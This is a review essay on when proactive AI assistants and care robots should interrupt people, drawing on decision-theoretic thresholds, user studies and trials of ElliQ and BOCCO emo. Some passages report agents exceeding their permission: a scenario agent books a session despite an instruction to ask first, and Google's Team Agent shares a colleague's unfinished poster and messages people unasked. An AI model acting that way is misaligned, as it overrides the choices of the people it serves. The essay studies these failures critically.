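A system can also wait. The person may become less busy, so interrupting them would be less disruptive, but the help may lose its value in the meantime.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) compares the value of an email alert with the cost of the interruption. People check their email sooner or later without any alert, so an alert is worth only what they gain by learning the news earlier. Suppose a message loses 10 cents of value for every minute it goes unread, and its recipient would look in 20 minutes anyway. Alerting them now is worth $2, so if the interruption costs $3, the system should hold the message. If a second message of the same kind arrives a moment later, one alert about both is worth about $4 and may cost little more than $3, so the system should send it. The same reasoning favours a single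 morning brief over a string of notifications.

How long should a system hold a message? Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, studied a policy of waiting until the person is free or until a time limit passes, whichever comes first. If the person becomes free first, the only cost is the delay. If the limit comes first, the person bears both the delay and the interruption. In the simplest version, where a busy person is equally likely to become free in any given second, the system should roughly keep waiting as long as:

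cost of one more second's delay < chance of becoming free in that second × interruption cost

Achlioptas and Horvitz examined logs from 113 people at Microsoft over three working days. Each person had told the system what counted as busy, based on which program they had open and whether there was conversation in the office. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. If an interruption costs $1, each extra second of waiting therefore saves about 2.3 cents, so anything that loses value more slowly than that should wait. These figures come from office workers in 2005 and won't fit other settings. A woman who has gone back to sleep won't be free in 43 seconds, and if she may be having a stroke, delay is too harmful for the robot to wait for a convenient moment.

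There is some evidence of how quickly clarification loses its value to an AI agent working on a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. On a set of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it at 30% gave only 50%, and by 70% there was no benefit. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost value more gradually, though supplying them at 90% was worse than never supplying them (25% success compared with 33%). Some of these figures come from small samples, and the study didn't measure how much a question disrupts the user. Still, if an agent delays a question about the goal to avoid interrupting,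 the answer may come too late to help.

Help can also come too early. *FLUID* (2026), which evaluates AI guidance through practical tasks, gives each piece of help a time window. The window opens when the user finishes speaking or first shows a need, and closes when the help stops being useful.

A fuller version of Horvitz's rule therefore counts the chance to act later as part of the value of staying silent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the best action available now with the value of observing for longer and then choosing well. If the robot waits ten more seconds, it may see the woman take out a glass. When waiting does little harm and more evidence is coming, acting now needs a stronger case than the one-off threshold suggests.

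### PRISM and the chance of being accepted

People sometimes turn down help that they need. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates both the probability n that a person needs help and the probability a that they would accept an offer. It assigns a penalty, C_FA, to making an offer that the person refuses, and another, C_FN, to staying silent when they needed help and would have accepted it.

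Making an offer has an expected cost of (1 − a) × C_FA, because it goes wrong only if the person refuses. Silence has an expected cost of a × n × C_FN. The system should speak when the first is no greater than the second, which rearranges to:

a ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + n × C_FN)

Suppose that failing to give needed help is twice as bad as making an offer the user refuses. If the user is 90% likely to need help, the system should speak when the user is at least 36% likely to accept. That threshold rises to 65% if the user is only 27% likely to need help.

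PRISM also saves computing power on easy cases. A quick pass estimates both probabilities, and the system reasons at greater length only when the chance of acceptance is within a small margin of the threshold. With a margin of 0.1, about 11% of cases received the longer reasoning, and unwanted offers fell from 29% of all offers to 21%.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. In the main comparison, their small trained model caught 99% of the moments when people wanted help, and 23% of its offers were unwanted, compared with about half for an earlier model trained for the same benchmark. When the researchers assumed that help was needed and used only the probability that the user would accept it, the share of unwanted offers rose to 62.5%.

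These results support the formula less strongly than they appear to. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each person needed help and would accept it, and although they agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, nobody in the clips received an offer. The formula also depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that needs rated at 30% turn out to be real about 30% of the time. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than the formula with an untrained model's raw estimates. According to an appendix, the code used a different threshold for all reported results, n × C_FN ÷ (C_FA + n × C_FN). That threshold rises as the need becomes more likely, but the derivation requires it to fall. The scores may therefore reflect the training more than the rule.

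PRISM's definition of a false alarm is also a problem. An offer that the person accepts but didn't need isn't penalized, while one that they needed but refused counts fully as an error. That may be reasonable for a programmer who knows what they want, but it is less reasonable for someone who skips the soap and tells COACH "No thank you".

### Who sets the utilities?

Someone has to choose the numbers behind every threshold in this section. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. The system in *Coordinates* (2013) let people put a dollar cost on interruptions at different levels of busyness. Most people could probably say what they would pay to avoid a phone call during a meeting, but it is much harder to rate how bad missing a fall would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

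The people choosing the threshold may also have their own interests. A company that earns more when people use its assistant has a reason to treat false alarms as minor. The woman's daughter, who worries about falls, would probably set a lower threshold than her mother, who dislikes being watched.

Designers can't avoid choosing how to weigh a missed need against a false alarm. As Horvitz points out, a threshold set directly still implies a set of utilities. A company whose robot acts once there is a 10% chance that someone needs help is treating a missed need as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there thought about it in those terms. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people dispute them.

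The numbers often don't need to be exact either. For the 27% alert, asking is better than silence as long as the utility of a missed need is below about 0.44, so a family only has to decide whether their value is above or below that. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. People value their attention differently, and an agent can't know in advance by how much, so the paper reports how highly a user would have to value their attention to switch to an agent that asks less. In its simulated customer-service tasks, a limit of one to three questions cut the burden on users by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward that agents earned with unlimited questions.

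This doesn't settle whose numbers to use when mother and daughter disagree. Some considerations should also be fixed limits rather than factors to weigh. Tang, Cao and colleagues treat permission as a limit on which actions the system may consider, so no estimated benefit, however large, can justify something the person hasn't authorised. Fu and colleagues want a limit in the other direction, so that a system weighing help against interruption can't suppress a critical security warning.

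### When one approach affects the next

Horvitz's basic calculation treats each decision separately, but people remember being bothered, and COACH's false alarms undermined its later prompts. If a robot asks the woman "Are you all right?" on 40 nights when she is fine, she may ignore the question on a later night when something is wrong.

The rule can account for this by including the later damage in the utility of a false alarm. If each false alarm also reduces the value of future help by 0.1, its utility falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the threshold for acting rises from 40% to about 45%. A welcome approach might build trust and lower the threshold. Tang, Cao and colleagues use a more general version, which adds an action's immediate benefit to the value of the situation it leaves behind, including the state of the relationship. They also limit the total interruption over time.

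That answers the objection in theory, but someone still has to measure the later damage. Because missed needs leave so little trace, a system that learns only from acceptances will come to favour moments when people readily say yes, and may overlook people who would have benefited more. Tang, Cao and colleagues also warn against simply maximising trust, which can be misplaced. An points out that mobile health researchers can randomise prompts and check them against an outcome they have already validated, but that general-purpose assistants have no agreed outcome to check against. Until they have one, a figure such as 0.1 is a guess, and a cap on the number of interruptions is a cruder but more dependable safeguard.

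### Needs the person doesn't know about

In Horvitz's analysis, p is the probability that the user has a particular goal, but someone may need help without having any such goal. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that most work on proactive systems also treats the goals and relevant considerations as settled, leaving the system to decide only when and how to help. This omits cases where the person doesn't realise that anything is missing, which may be where unrequested help is most valuable.

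Suppose the woman has been up at three on most nights since she started taking a new tablet, but hasn't connected the two. She has no goal of reviewing her medication, so a system that estimates her goals will give that one a probability near zero. If the robot asks whether she needs anything, she will say no whether or not the tablet is the cause, so the robot will learn almost nothing from her answer. PRISM may also favour silence if its estimate of acceptance reflects how interested she would be in advice about tablets.

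Part of the problem goes away if p is the probability that she needs help, rather than that she wants it, and if the utilities reflect what she would endorse once she understood the situation. Tang, Cao and colleagues include benefits of this kind in their model. The rule can then favour telling her something over asking a question. For example, the system might mention at breakfast that the bad nights began in the same week as the tablets.

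The drawback of this repair is that the system now decides what is good for her, and it may be wrong in a way that its probabilities don't reveal. Kaur and colleagues stress that uncertainty estimates cover only the possibilities a system already represents. If a robot represents only thirst, dizziness and confusion, it will divide 100% of the probability among those three, and may assign a high probability to confusion when the real cause is the tablet.

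They would limit how far the system goes by how well it can justify its understanding of the situation. It should explore and keep its interventions reversible when its grounds are weak, and do anything consequential or hard to undo only when they are strong. By that standard, the robot may mention the coincidence of dates and suggest that she talk to her doctor, but it shouldn't cancel the prescription or keep the tablets from her.

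This seems the right way to handle such cases, because a mistaken remark at breakfast does little harm and leaves the decision with her. But Kaur and colleagues make a philosophical argument without testing a system, and they don't provide a way to measure how well a system understands a situation. The system's own confidence can't serve as that measure, since it may be high only because the system didn't consider the right explanation.

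## When do users of AI assistants welcome an unrequested message?

To apply Horvitz's rule, a designer needs a figure for how much an unwanted message bothers someone, and most designers simply choose one. Studies of assistants that speak first provide some evidence for this figure, because they record what people accept, dismiss and later complain about.

People object to unrequested messages for four main reasons: the message comes at a bad time, it is useless to the recipient, it breaks an unwritten social rule, or the system has done something without permission. These problems need different remedies. Waiting ten minutes can fix a badly timed message, but not one that reveals a colleague's unfinished work.

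### Bad timing and task boundaries

A task boundary is a natural break in an activity, such as the moment after someone finishes a piece of work. Research on interruptions suggests that mental workload falls at these points, so people have more attention to spare. In the middle of a task, a message competes with whatever the person is trying to keep in mind.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 15 professional programmers over five days of their ordinary work. The researchers added a feature to Fleet, a JetBrains code editor, that offered to improve the quality of the programmer's code. The offer appeared after a commit (when a programmer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history), after the programmer gave the editor's AI a vague instruction, and after the programmer rejected an edit the AI had proposed.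 The programmer could open the suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

Of the feature's 229 offers, 155 followed a commit, and programmers opened 52% of those. Another 39 followed a declined edit, and programmers opened 31% of those and dismissed 62%. One programmer said the offers after a declined edit felt "like advertisement". Another explained that after a commit they were still in the mindset to submit good code.

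The results fit the theory of task boundaries, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. A programmer who has just declined the AI's edit has a reason to refuse more of its work whenever it is offered. Offers that followed vague instructions also came in the middle of a task, yet programmers opened 46% of those 35 offers, not far below the rate after commits. The low rate after declined edits may therefore be due as much to the programmer having just rejected the AI's work as to the interruption.

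Kuo and colleagues also timed how long programmers took to accept or copy suggested code once it appeared. The average was 45.4 seconds when the feature had started the chat and 101.4 seconds when the programmer had. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to good timing, but they compared unrequested help with requested help, and did not compare unrequested help at good and bad moments. The suggestions also differed in kind. Example code that the programmer had to adapt made up 42% of the suggestions in requested chats and only 15% in unrequested ones, where most were changes ready to apply. Ready-made changes probably take less time to deal with, whoever starts the chat.

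### Waiting, or saying nothing

A system that detects a bad moment can hold its message for later or drop it. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested both options with 41 people who rode in a simulated self-driving car while wearing virtual-reality headsets. At different times, the passengers watched the road or used a phone to watch videos or do a counting task with regular breaks.

Each passenger rode with two versions of a voice agent. One announced every event immediately. The other spoke at once, waited about 20 seconds or said nothing, following a plan the researchers had drawn up beforehand based on how much each event mattered and what the passenger was doing. Passengers then rated how interrupted they felt and how useful the communication was, from 1 to 7. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the agent that always spoke and the second is for the selective one.

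| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective agent | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching videos | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching videos | Waited | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
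| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |

Delaying the car's message made it less of an interruption without making it detectably less useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but people missed having the information, even when they could see the pedestrian themselves. One passenger said hearing a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Hamid and colleagues suggest a car could acknowledge an important event in a few words and leave the details for later.

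Averaged over all six events, people rated the selective agent's communication as more appropriate than that of the agent that always spoke (5.1 against 4.5), but they didn't trust its decisions more. People who trusted self-driving cars least before the study tended to prefer the agent that always spoke, perhaps because they wanted more proof that the car was monitoring its surroundings.

Both agents gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, yet passengers found it slightly more interrupting from the selective agent. An announcement may stand out more from an agent that is usually quiet, or the difference may be chance. Either way, small differences elsewhere in the table deserve some caution.

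A system can also wait until the person has finished for the day. Oh and colleagues gave 30 participants written scenarios, including some in which an agent could help either at once or overnight. In one, a person finishing a job application has 10 points of AI usage left and needs 8 of them for the application. The agent offers to spend 6 on a work history for the next application. Across three scenarios of this kind, participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases. They accepted overnight help in 97.8% of cases, even though they would have to correct it in the morning.

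That gap overstates how much people care about timing, because the immediate help would have damaged the work they were doing. The two percentages also come from separate questions. In a fairer comparison, the immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened neither the deadline nor the person's resources, and participants still preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of cases. All these results come from written scenarios, and people may be more patient with an imaginary flawed draft than with a real one they have to fix before work.

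### Making a message easy to ignore

Software can easily detect a boundary such as a commit, but many activities have no such clear boundary, and a pause in typing can mean several things. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by letting writers decide what should prompt a suggestion and making each suggestion easy to ignore.

Sixteen employees of a large software company used the researchers' text editor for a week. Each employee created AI "partners" with particular roles, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument. The employees chose which events should prompt a check on whether a partner should step in: a five-second pause, the end of a sentence or the selection of text. They also described when a partner's help would be relevant, such as when a claim lacked evidence. When one of these events occurred, a language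 model used the draft, the writer's goal and the last 15 seconds of typing to select one partner, two or none.

A chosen partner appeared beside the text as a small tag with a name and an emoji. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked it, the partner offered a suggestion phrased as a question, such as how a tennis player's training routine might illustrate the point just made. The partner changed the draft only if the writer asked.

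Participants often ignored the tags to keep their train of thought. When they opened one, they used the suggestion to find ideas or check their own writing. They found the small tags and the questions less intrusive than more prominent or directive help. Their satisfaction averaged 8.2 out of 10 and rose over the week. Zhang and colleagues concluded that unrequested help worked when it suited the context and the writer's intentions and left the writer in control.

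The study tested only one version of the editor, so it can't show how much the fading tags contributed. The partners' work was also close to delegated work, since the writers had chosen what each partner should look for, and people may be more forgiving of an interruption they arranged themselves. Still, if ignoring a message takes no effort, a false alarm does less harm, and the system can reasonably send a message on weaker evidence.

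### Messages that are no use to the recipient

Even a well-timed message is unwelcome if the recipient has no use for it. Only 27% of the programmers in the JetBrains study rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable, although 66% said the feature helped them finish tasks faster. One complained that the feature summarised the changes in a commit and presented the summary as suggestions. Another found that it flagged necessary repetition in code as a problem.

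Irrelevant messages waste more time when a whole team receives them. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, an AI system that Google deployed in more than 20 of its teams over five months. The agent took part in group chats, shared documents and bug trackers. Without being asked, it could schedule meetings, file bugs and comment on how people spoke to each other. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams and deliberately chose both enthusiasts and critics, so the interviews show what kinds of things happened but not how often. Some co-authors had built the agent, but a separate group ran the interviews and did not share the raw answers with the builders.

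Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions and left comments asking people to fix them. One participant described developers arriving in the morning to a pile of notifications about these supposed errors, which "stole time away" from their work. Team Agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

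In another team, Team Agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The bugs may have mattered to somebody, but a vice-president does not normally fix them. Team Agent had treated the vice-president's presence in the team as a sign that they took part in the team's everyday work. To avoid this, a system has to work out whether a message is needed and who needs it.

It also sent some messages that people valued. It suggested a meeting when a discussion in the chat had gone on too long, and it told a participant privately that their work was drifting from the team's plan. One person credited it with finding a bug by a route no human would have tried, but also complained that its mistakes cluttered the team's documents.

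### Breaking unwritten rules

One participant had an unfinished poster in a folder shared with the team. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster, and the participant recalled thinking, "No, no, no. It's not ready."

The timing was reasonable, the link was relevant to the conversation, and Team Agent had permission to open the folder. But a human colleague with the same access would probably have understood that the participant should decide when to show the poster. Permission to read something does not determine who else should see it, and one interviewee said that even engineers sometimes struggled to tell which information to share widely.

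A strict rule can prevent some of these mistakes but can also make the agent less useful. Team Agent's developers protected confidences by stopping the agent from using private conversations in group chats. One participant pointed out that a good programme manager uses what people say in private, without repeating it, to decide how to run a project. The rule prevented Team Agent from doing this in group chats.

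Even a polite suggestion can put people in an awkward position. Team Agent sometimes misidentified a lively discussion between colleagues with different views as a conflict and proposed a meeting. Someone then had to decline a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted. A writer can ignore a tag in a writing editor without this awkwardness, because nobody else is waiting for an answer.

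People disagreed about what counted as rude. When an engineering lead told Team Agent in a public channel to stop talking, it privately asked the lead to give such feedback in private in future. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot with the team. Another participant was "freaked" out when it sent a private message objecting to the tone of a sarcastic joke. One team gave the agent a name and called it a teammate, while a member of another team said, "My teammates are humans". Some people wanted the agent to challenge them, and others thought that only a human manager should give that kind of feedback.

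Reactions were so divided that no single personality or level of frankness would have pleased everyone. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams set their own rules for how an agent behaves. That would help when teams differ from each other, but it would not settle disagreements within a team, because all its members share the same chat.

The agent also harmed some people it hadn't messaged. Participants said they felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations to places the agent couldn't access. One described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues assumed a request for help was being handled because the agent had responded, even though it wasn't helping.

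### Going beyond what people allowed

Team Agent already had several safeguards. Everyone on a team signed a consent form before the agent joined. Teams could set up an allow list so that it started private conversations only with people who had agreed to receive them. Adding the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug stopped the agent from reading that item, and a team could remove the agent from a chat at any time.

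These safeguards didn't always leave people feeling that they had agreed. One participant complained about the private messages and couldn't remember anyone on the team accepting them. Someone can sign a form for a new tool without expecting it to message them privately about their jokes. Another participant felt that the system had been "thrust upon us", which affected how they saw everything it did. Qadri and colleagues note that such safeguards depend on how a team's administrator sets them up and explains them.

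The scenario study by Oh and colleagues tested a clearer breach of permission. In one scenario, a person taking a language class tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding review sessions to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and tells the person afterward. The session is useful and clashes with nothing, so the agent's only fault is ignoring the instruction.

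When the person in the scenario required approval, 68.3% of participants' choices favored an agent that asked first but left out a detail over one that did complete work without asking. When the person had told the agent to go ahead alone, 85% of choices favored an agent that did complete work but asked for approval anyway over one that obeyed but did incomplete work. An unnecessary question seems to be a smaller fault than acting without required approval, which supports asking when a system is unsure how much it may do alone.

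### How trust falls and recovers

Oh and colleagues had participants read logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week and rate their trust in it three times, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the agent chose the wrong intervention depth after getting it right, trust fell by 1.86 points on average, although its work was correct throughout. When it got the depth right again, trust rose by only 1.27 points.

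In one sequence, the agent respected the person's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again. Participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71), but their trust in the agent was 4.43 at the start and 3.43 at the end. They weren't sure it would act the same way next time, which is sensible given that it had already ignored an instruction once.

The exact figures may not carry over to real use. Participants read about a whole week in a few minutes and gave their final rating after only one correct action. A real user might forgive an agent's mistakes over months, or might switch it off after the first one and never see it improve. At Google, one participant started ignoring Team Agent early on after learning "not to trust it".

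### Autonomy that has to be earned

Several people who worked with Team Agent thought it had started with too much freedom. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more responsibility after doing them well. One team took this approach and restricted the agent to low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where members could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them.

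Qadri and colleagues recommend the same approach, in which a team limits what an agent may do unasked and relaxes the limits as the agent proves reliable. The results on trust are a reason to start cautiously, since an early mistake is hard to make up for. But the researchers did not compare teams that started cautiously with teams that didn't, so the recommendation is based on what participants thought would work.

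Judging an agent by its record is also harder than judging a new employee by theirs. A participant observed that Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong", a combination that is rare in people. If an agent has filed fifty useful bug reports, a team has good reason to let it file more unasked, but little reason to let it comment on a colleague's tone. It therefore makes more sense to extend an agent's freedom one type of action at a time.

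Software updates complicate this further, because a new version may not behave like the one the team came to trust. Users also may not know whether their corrections still apply. One participant told Team Agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant did not know where it had stored the instruction.

### When people dislike help that may be working

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether people liked a message or chose to open it, not whether it helped them. A study of student teams illustrates the difference. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in the group chats of 17 teams on a university course, and analysed data from 48 students who agreed to take part. The teams worked on problems together for about ten minutes a week. The agent decided when to speak, and the system held it to roughly 30% of the conversation.

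In nine teams, the agent challenged the group when it agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and pointed out overlooked contributions, but was not allowed to offer solutions. The researchers assigned the roles at random and analysed four sessions, leaving out one with a technical fault and another with a much longer task.

Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet by the end, teams with this agent rated themselves higher than other teams did on how well they combined ideas and dealt with disagreements, although they had started with lower ratings. Their language in spoken reflections also became more positive.

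A company that judged the two agents by their helpfulness ratings would have dropped the encouraging one, possibly by mistake. But Nixon and colleagues don't credit that agent with the improvement. The teams that found their agent least helpful improved the most, so students may have grown closer by putting up with it together. The study had no teams without an agent, and the teamwork ratings came from the students themselves, so it can't show whether either agent made a team work better.

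Students also rated the agent as more helpful in sessions when it contributed more, which suggests that people don't always want an assistant to say less. Their trust in AI before the course made no detectable difference, whereas passengers' prior trust in self-driving cars strongly affected how they judged a quieter agent. This may be because students can read and judge what a teammate contributes, while a passenger who hears nothing has to guess whether the car has noticed the pedestrian and may rely on what they already believed.

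### Small samples and unusual users

The studies are small enough that a few people could change the results. In the JetBrains study, programmers opened 52% of offers after a commit and 31% after a declined edit, a gap of 21 percentage points. If every offer were an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would be about 5 to 37 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same people received many of the offers and one enthusiast could account for a good share of them.

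People who dislike an assistant may stop using it. The JetBrains feature was active on 18 machines on the first day and on 8 by the fifth. Kuo and colleagues report that reactions stayed stable over the week, but that result partly reflects who kept using the feature. Five days is also too short to learn whether programmers would still read the suggestions after six months.

None of the studies measured well what happened when a system should have spoken and didn't. To protect privacy, Kuo and colleagues collected no code, so they could not check whether the suggestions improved it or whether ignoring them left bugs in it. The ratings in the driving study come closest, since they show that people wanted information the agent withheld, but the driving was simulated, so nobody could be harmed.

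The participants were also unusually comfortable with technology. Most were programmers, employees of technology companies or students, and many already used AI every day. They could read a notification quickly, tell a bad suggestion from a good one and complain when something annoyed them. At work they had shared goals and visible milestones, such as a commit or a deadline, which gave a system clues about when to send a message and what would be relevant.

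An assistant in a home has fewer clues about when a message would be welcome. An older person who spends most of the day alone may have no task to interrupt, and may welcome a remark that a busy programmer would dismiss. But they may also find a voice harder to ignore than an on-screen message that fades, or have more trouble working out how to stop it.

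## What happened when care robots started the conversation?

Users of care robots may be lonely but have nothing in particular to ask for, so a robot that waits for a request could stay silent all day. Designers of office assistants rarely face this problem. Some care robots have now been in people's homes for months, and many of their users like them. But most studies compare having a robot with not having one, so it is harder to tell whether users benefit because the robot speaks first.

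### How ElliQ decides to speak

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a touchscreen. It chats, plays music and games, makes video calls and gives reminders. Its upper part swivels towards the person and lights up when it talks, but it can't move around the home.

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot starts a conversation. A camera and microphone pick up what is happening in the room. An algorithm determines whether the robot speaks and what it suggests, based on the person's habits, the mood of what they say, their reactions to earlier suggestions and the time of day.

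Intuition Robotics' *Proactivity 101* (2019) gives the example of someone who wants to stay closer to their family. If they haven't spoken to a relative for a while, ElliQ may offer to make a video call. It adjusts later suggestions based on how they responded and whether the call served their goal. If they are busy or have friends over, it is meant to stay quiet, perhaps turning slightly towards them as they enter the room. The company says ElliQ also learns how often, when and in what tone each person likes to be approached.

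Outsiders can't check how well this works. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024), in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, point out that the software is proprietary, so it is unclear how ElliQ learns from its users. The published descriptions also don't cover how the company weighs making an unwanted remark against leaving someone lonely, a trade-off that Horvitz's rule would make explicit. The company decided how often ElliQ approaches users partly by testing it with about 200 people in 2018 and 2019.

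Broadbent and colleagues also write that a user's "trust" in ElliQ can be classified by how often, consistently and deeply they interact with it. This measures use, so someone who answers every prompt out of politeness would score well.

### What 173 users reported

Fifteen programmes in the United States and Canada, run by organisations such as government agencies and clinics, gave older people the ElliQ robot for free. Broadbent and colleagues report a survey of users who had used it for at least 30 days. Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied. On average, they had registered with ElliQ more than nine months earlier.

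Among those who replied, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that ElliQ's companionship made them less lonely. In addition, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better since it arrived, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people.

The 105 people who didn't reply matter because they had used the robot on fewer days than those who did. Among everyone approached, the share who felt less lonely would be about 50% if none of the 105 did and about 87% if all of them did. The survey also left out anyone who stopped using the robot within the first month, the people most likely to have found it annoying.

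ElliQ itself presented the questions, and people may be reluctant to tell a robot that greets them every morning that it hasn't helped. Some of the paper's authors work for Intuition Robotics. The lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent of the University of Auckland, said in Demaitre (2024), *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company had mainly run the study itself. According to the same article, the study had "randomized controls", but the paper describes no control group and calls for randomised trials.

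The survey had no control group, so it can't show how people's loneliness would have changed without the robot. Someone who receives a robot soon after a bereavement may feel better nine months later with or without it. The survey also can't separate the effect of ElliQ starting conversations from the effects of its music, games or novelty, since every respondent's robot started conversations.

Some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ prompted them to talk or do an activity several times a day. The paper doesn't report how many. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ suited people who lived alone and didn't think of themselves as socially active.

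### What New York's 95% measured

In May 2022 New York State announced that it would give more than 800 ElliQ robots to older residents. On 1 August 2023, when it had delivered only some of them, its Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) published the best-known result in an announcement with Intuition Robotics, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). The title suggests that loneliness had nearly disappeared. Greg Olsen, the office's acting director, repeated the 95% figure to WAMC (2023), a public radio station.

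Taken literally, this would be an extraordinary effect. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, runs from 20 to 80, so someone who scored 40 would have to drop to 21 to lose 95% of their measurable loneliness.

The figure almost certainly doesn't mean that. According to Broadbent and colleagues, it came from 107 older people who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also among the 173 survey respondents. Two weeks after the announcement, *The Results Are In*, a company blog post by Andruszkiewicz (2023), reported that ElliQ had "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents" in the larger group. This is a percentage of people, and New York's 95% probably is too. Such a figure would be 95% even if 95 people in 100 each felt only very slightly less lonely.

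Even if 95.9% is a percentage of people, it is hard to reconcile with the 80% that Broadbent and colleagues report for what appears to be the same survey. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure uses a looser cut-off. For quality of life, the paper's figure rises from 74% to 90% when it includes people who answered "somewhat better", and counting the milder answers about loneliness could have had a similar effect.

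Intuition Robotics later repeated the 95% claim in *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) but explained it differently, saying that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six times a week, mostly for activities related to their well-being. Those figures measure use, which will rise when a robot starts conversations, whether or not anyone feels less lonely. In April and May 2020, ElliQ started 3.6 of the average user's 6.3 daily interactions.

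### A randomised trial in Japan

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) provides better evidence that a talking robot can reduce loneliness. The researchers recruited 73 people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone, felt lonely and had no cognitive or physical impairment. A computer randomly assigned 36 to receive a robot for four weeks and 37 to receive nothing until the study ended. Thirty-four people in each group completed the study. Their average age was 82, and 94% were women.

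The robot was BOCCO emo, a small humanoid that speaks messages aloud. People wrote much of what it said. When a participant told the robot about their day, it sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts and could answer at any hour. Relatives could also type messages for it to read out.

The robot BOCCO emo started conversations on a timetable. It delivered pre-programmed quizzes and small tasks in the morning and evening, and gave reminders about medicine, meals and appointments. It therefore didn't need to assess whether someone looked lonely or whether it was a good time to talk. Participants had an average of 5.5 exchanges a day with it.

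Both groups filled in the same questionnaires before and after the four weeks. The table shows the average change in each group and the difference between them, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Outcome | With robot | Without robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20–80) | −3.7 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Psychological well-being (0–25) | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0–24) | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
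| Contacts with friends and family per month | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

In the Japanese trial of BOCCO emo, loneliness fell and well-being rose by more than chance would easily explain. The trial found no clear effect on depression, self-rated health, laughter, confidence in managing one's health, trust in other people or how often participants saw or phoned anyone. Some participants said that the robot helped them connect with others, as did 56% of respondents in the ElliQ survey. But recorded contacts in the trial barely changed, so such answers may not mean that people have more contact with others. The estimate is imprecise, and a gain or loss of several contacts a month remains possible.

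The effect on loneliness was small, a little under 0.3 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. When they planned the trial, Murayama and Takase treated a difference of 7 points as meaningful, based on an earlier study of a robot seal. They found a difference less than half that size, and even the largest effect within the confidence interval was under 7 points. They suggest that Japanese people may be more reluctant to express loneliness, and that people living independently may gain less from a robot than residents of care homes.

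Participants also knew whether they had a robot, which could have influenced their answers. Because four weeks is a short time, novelty may explain some of the benefit.

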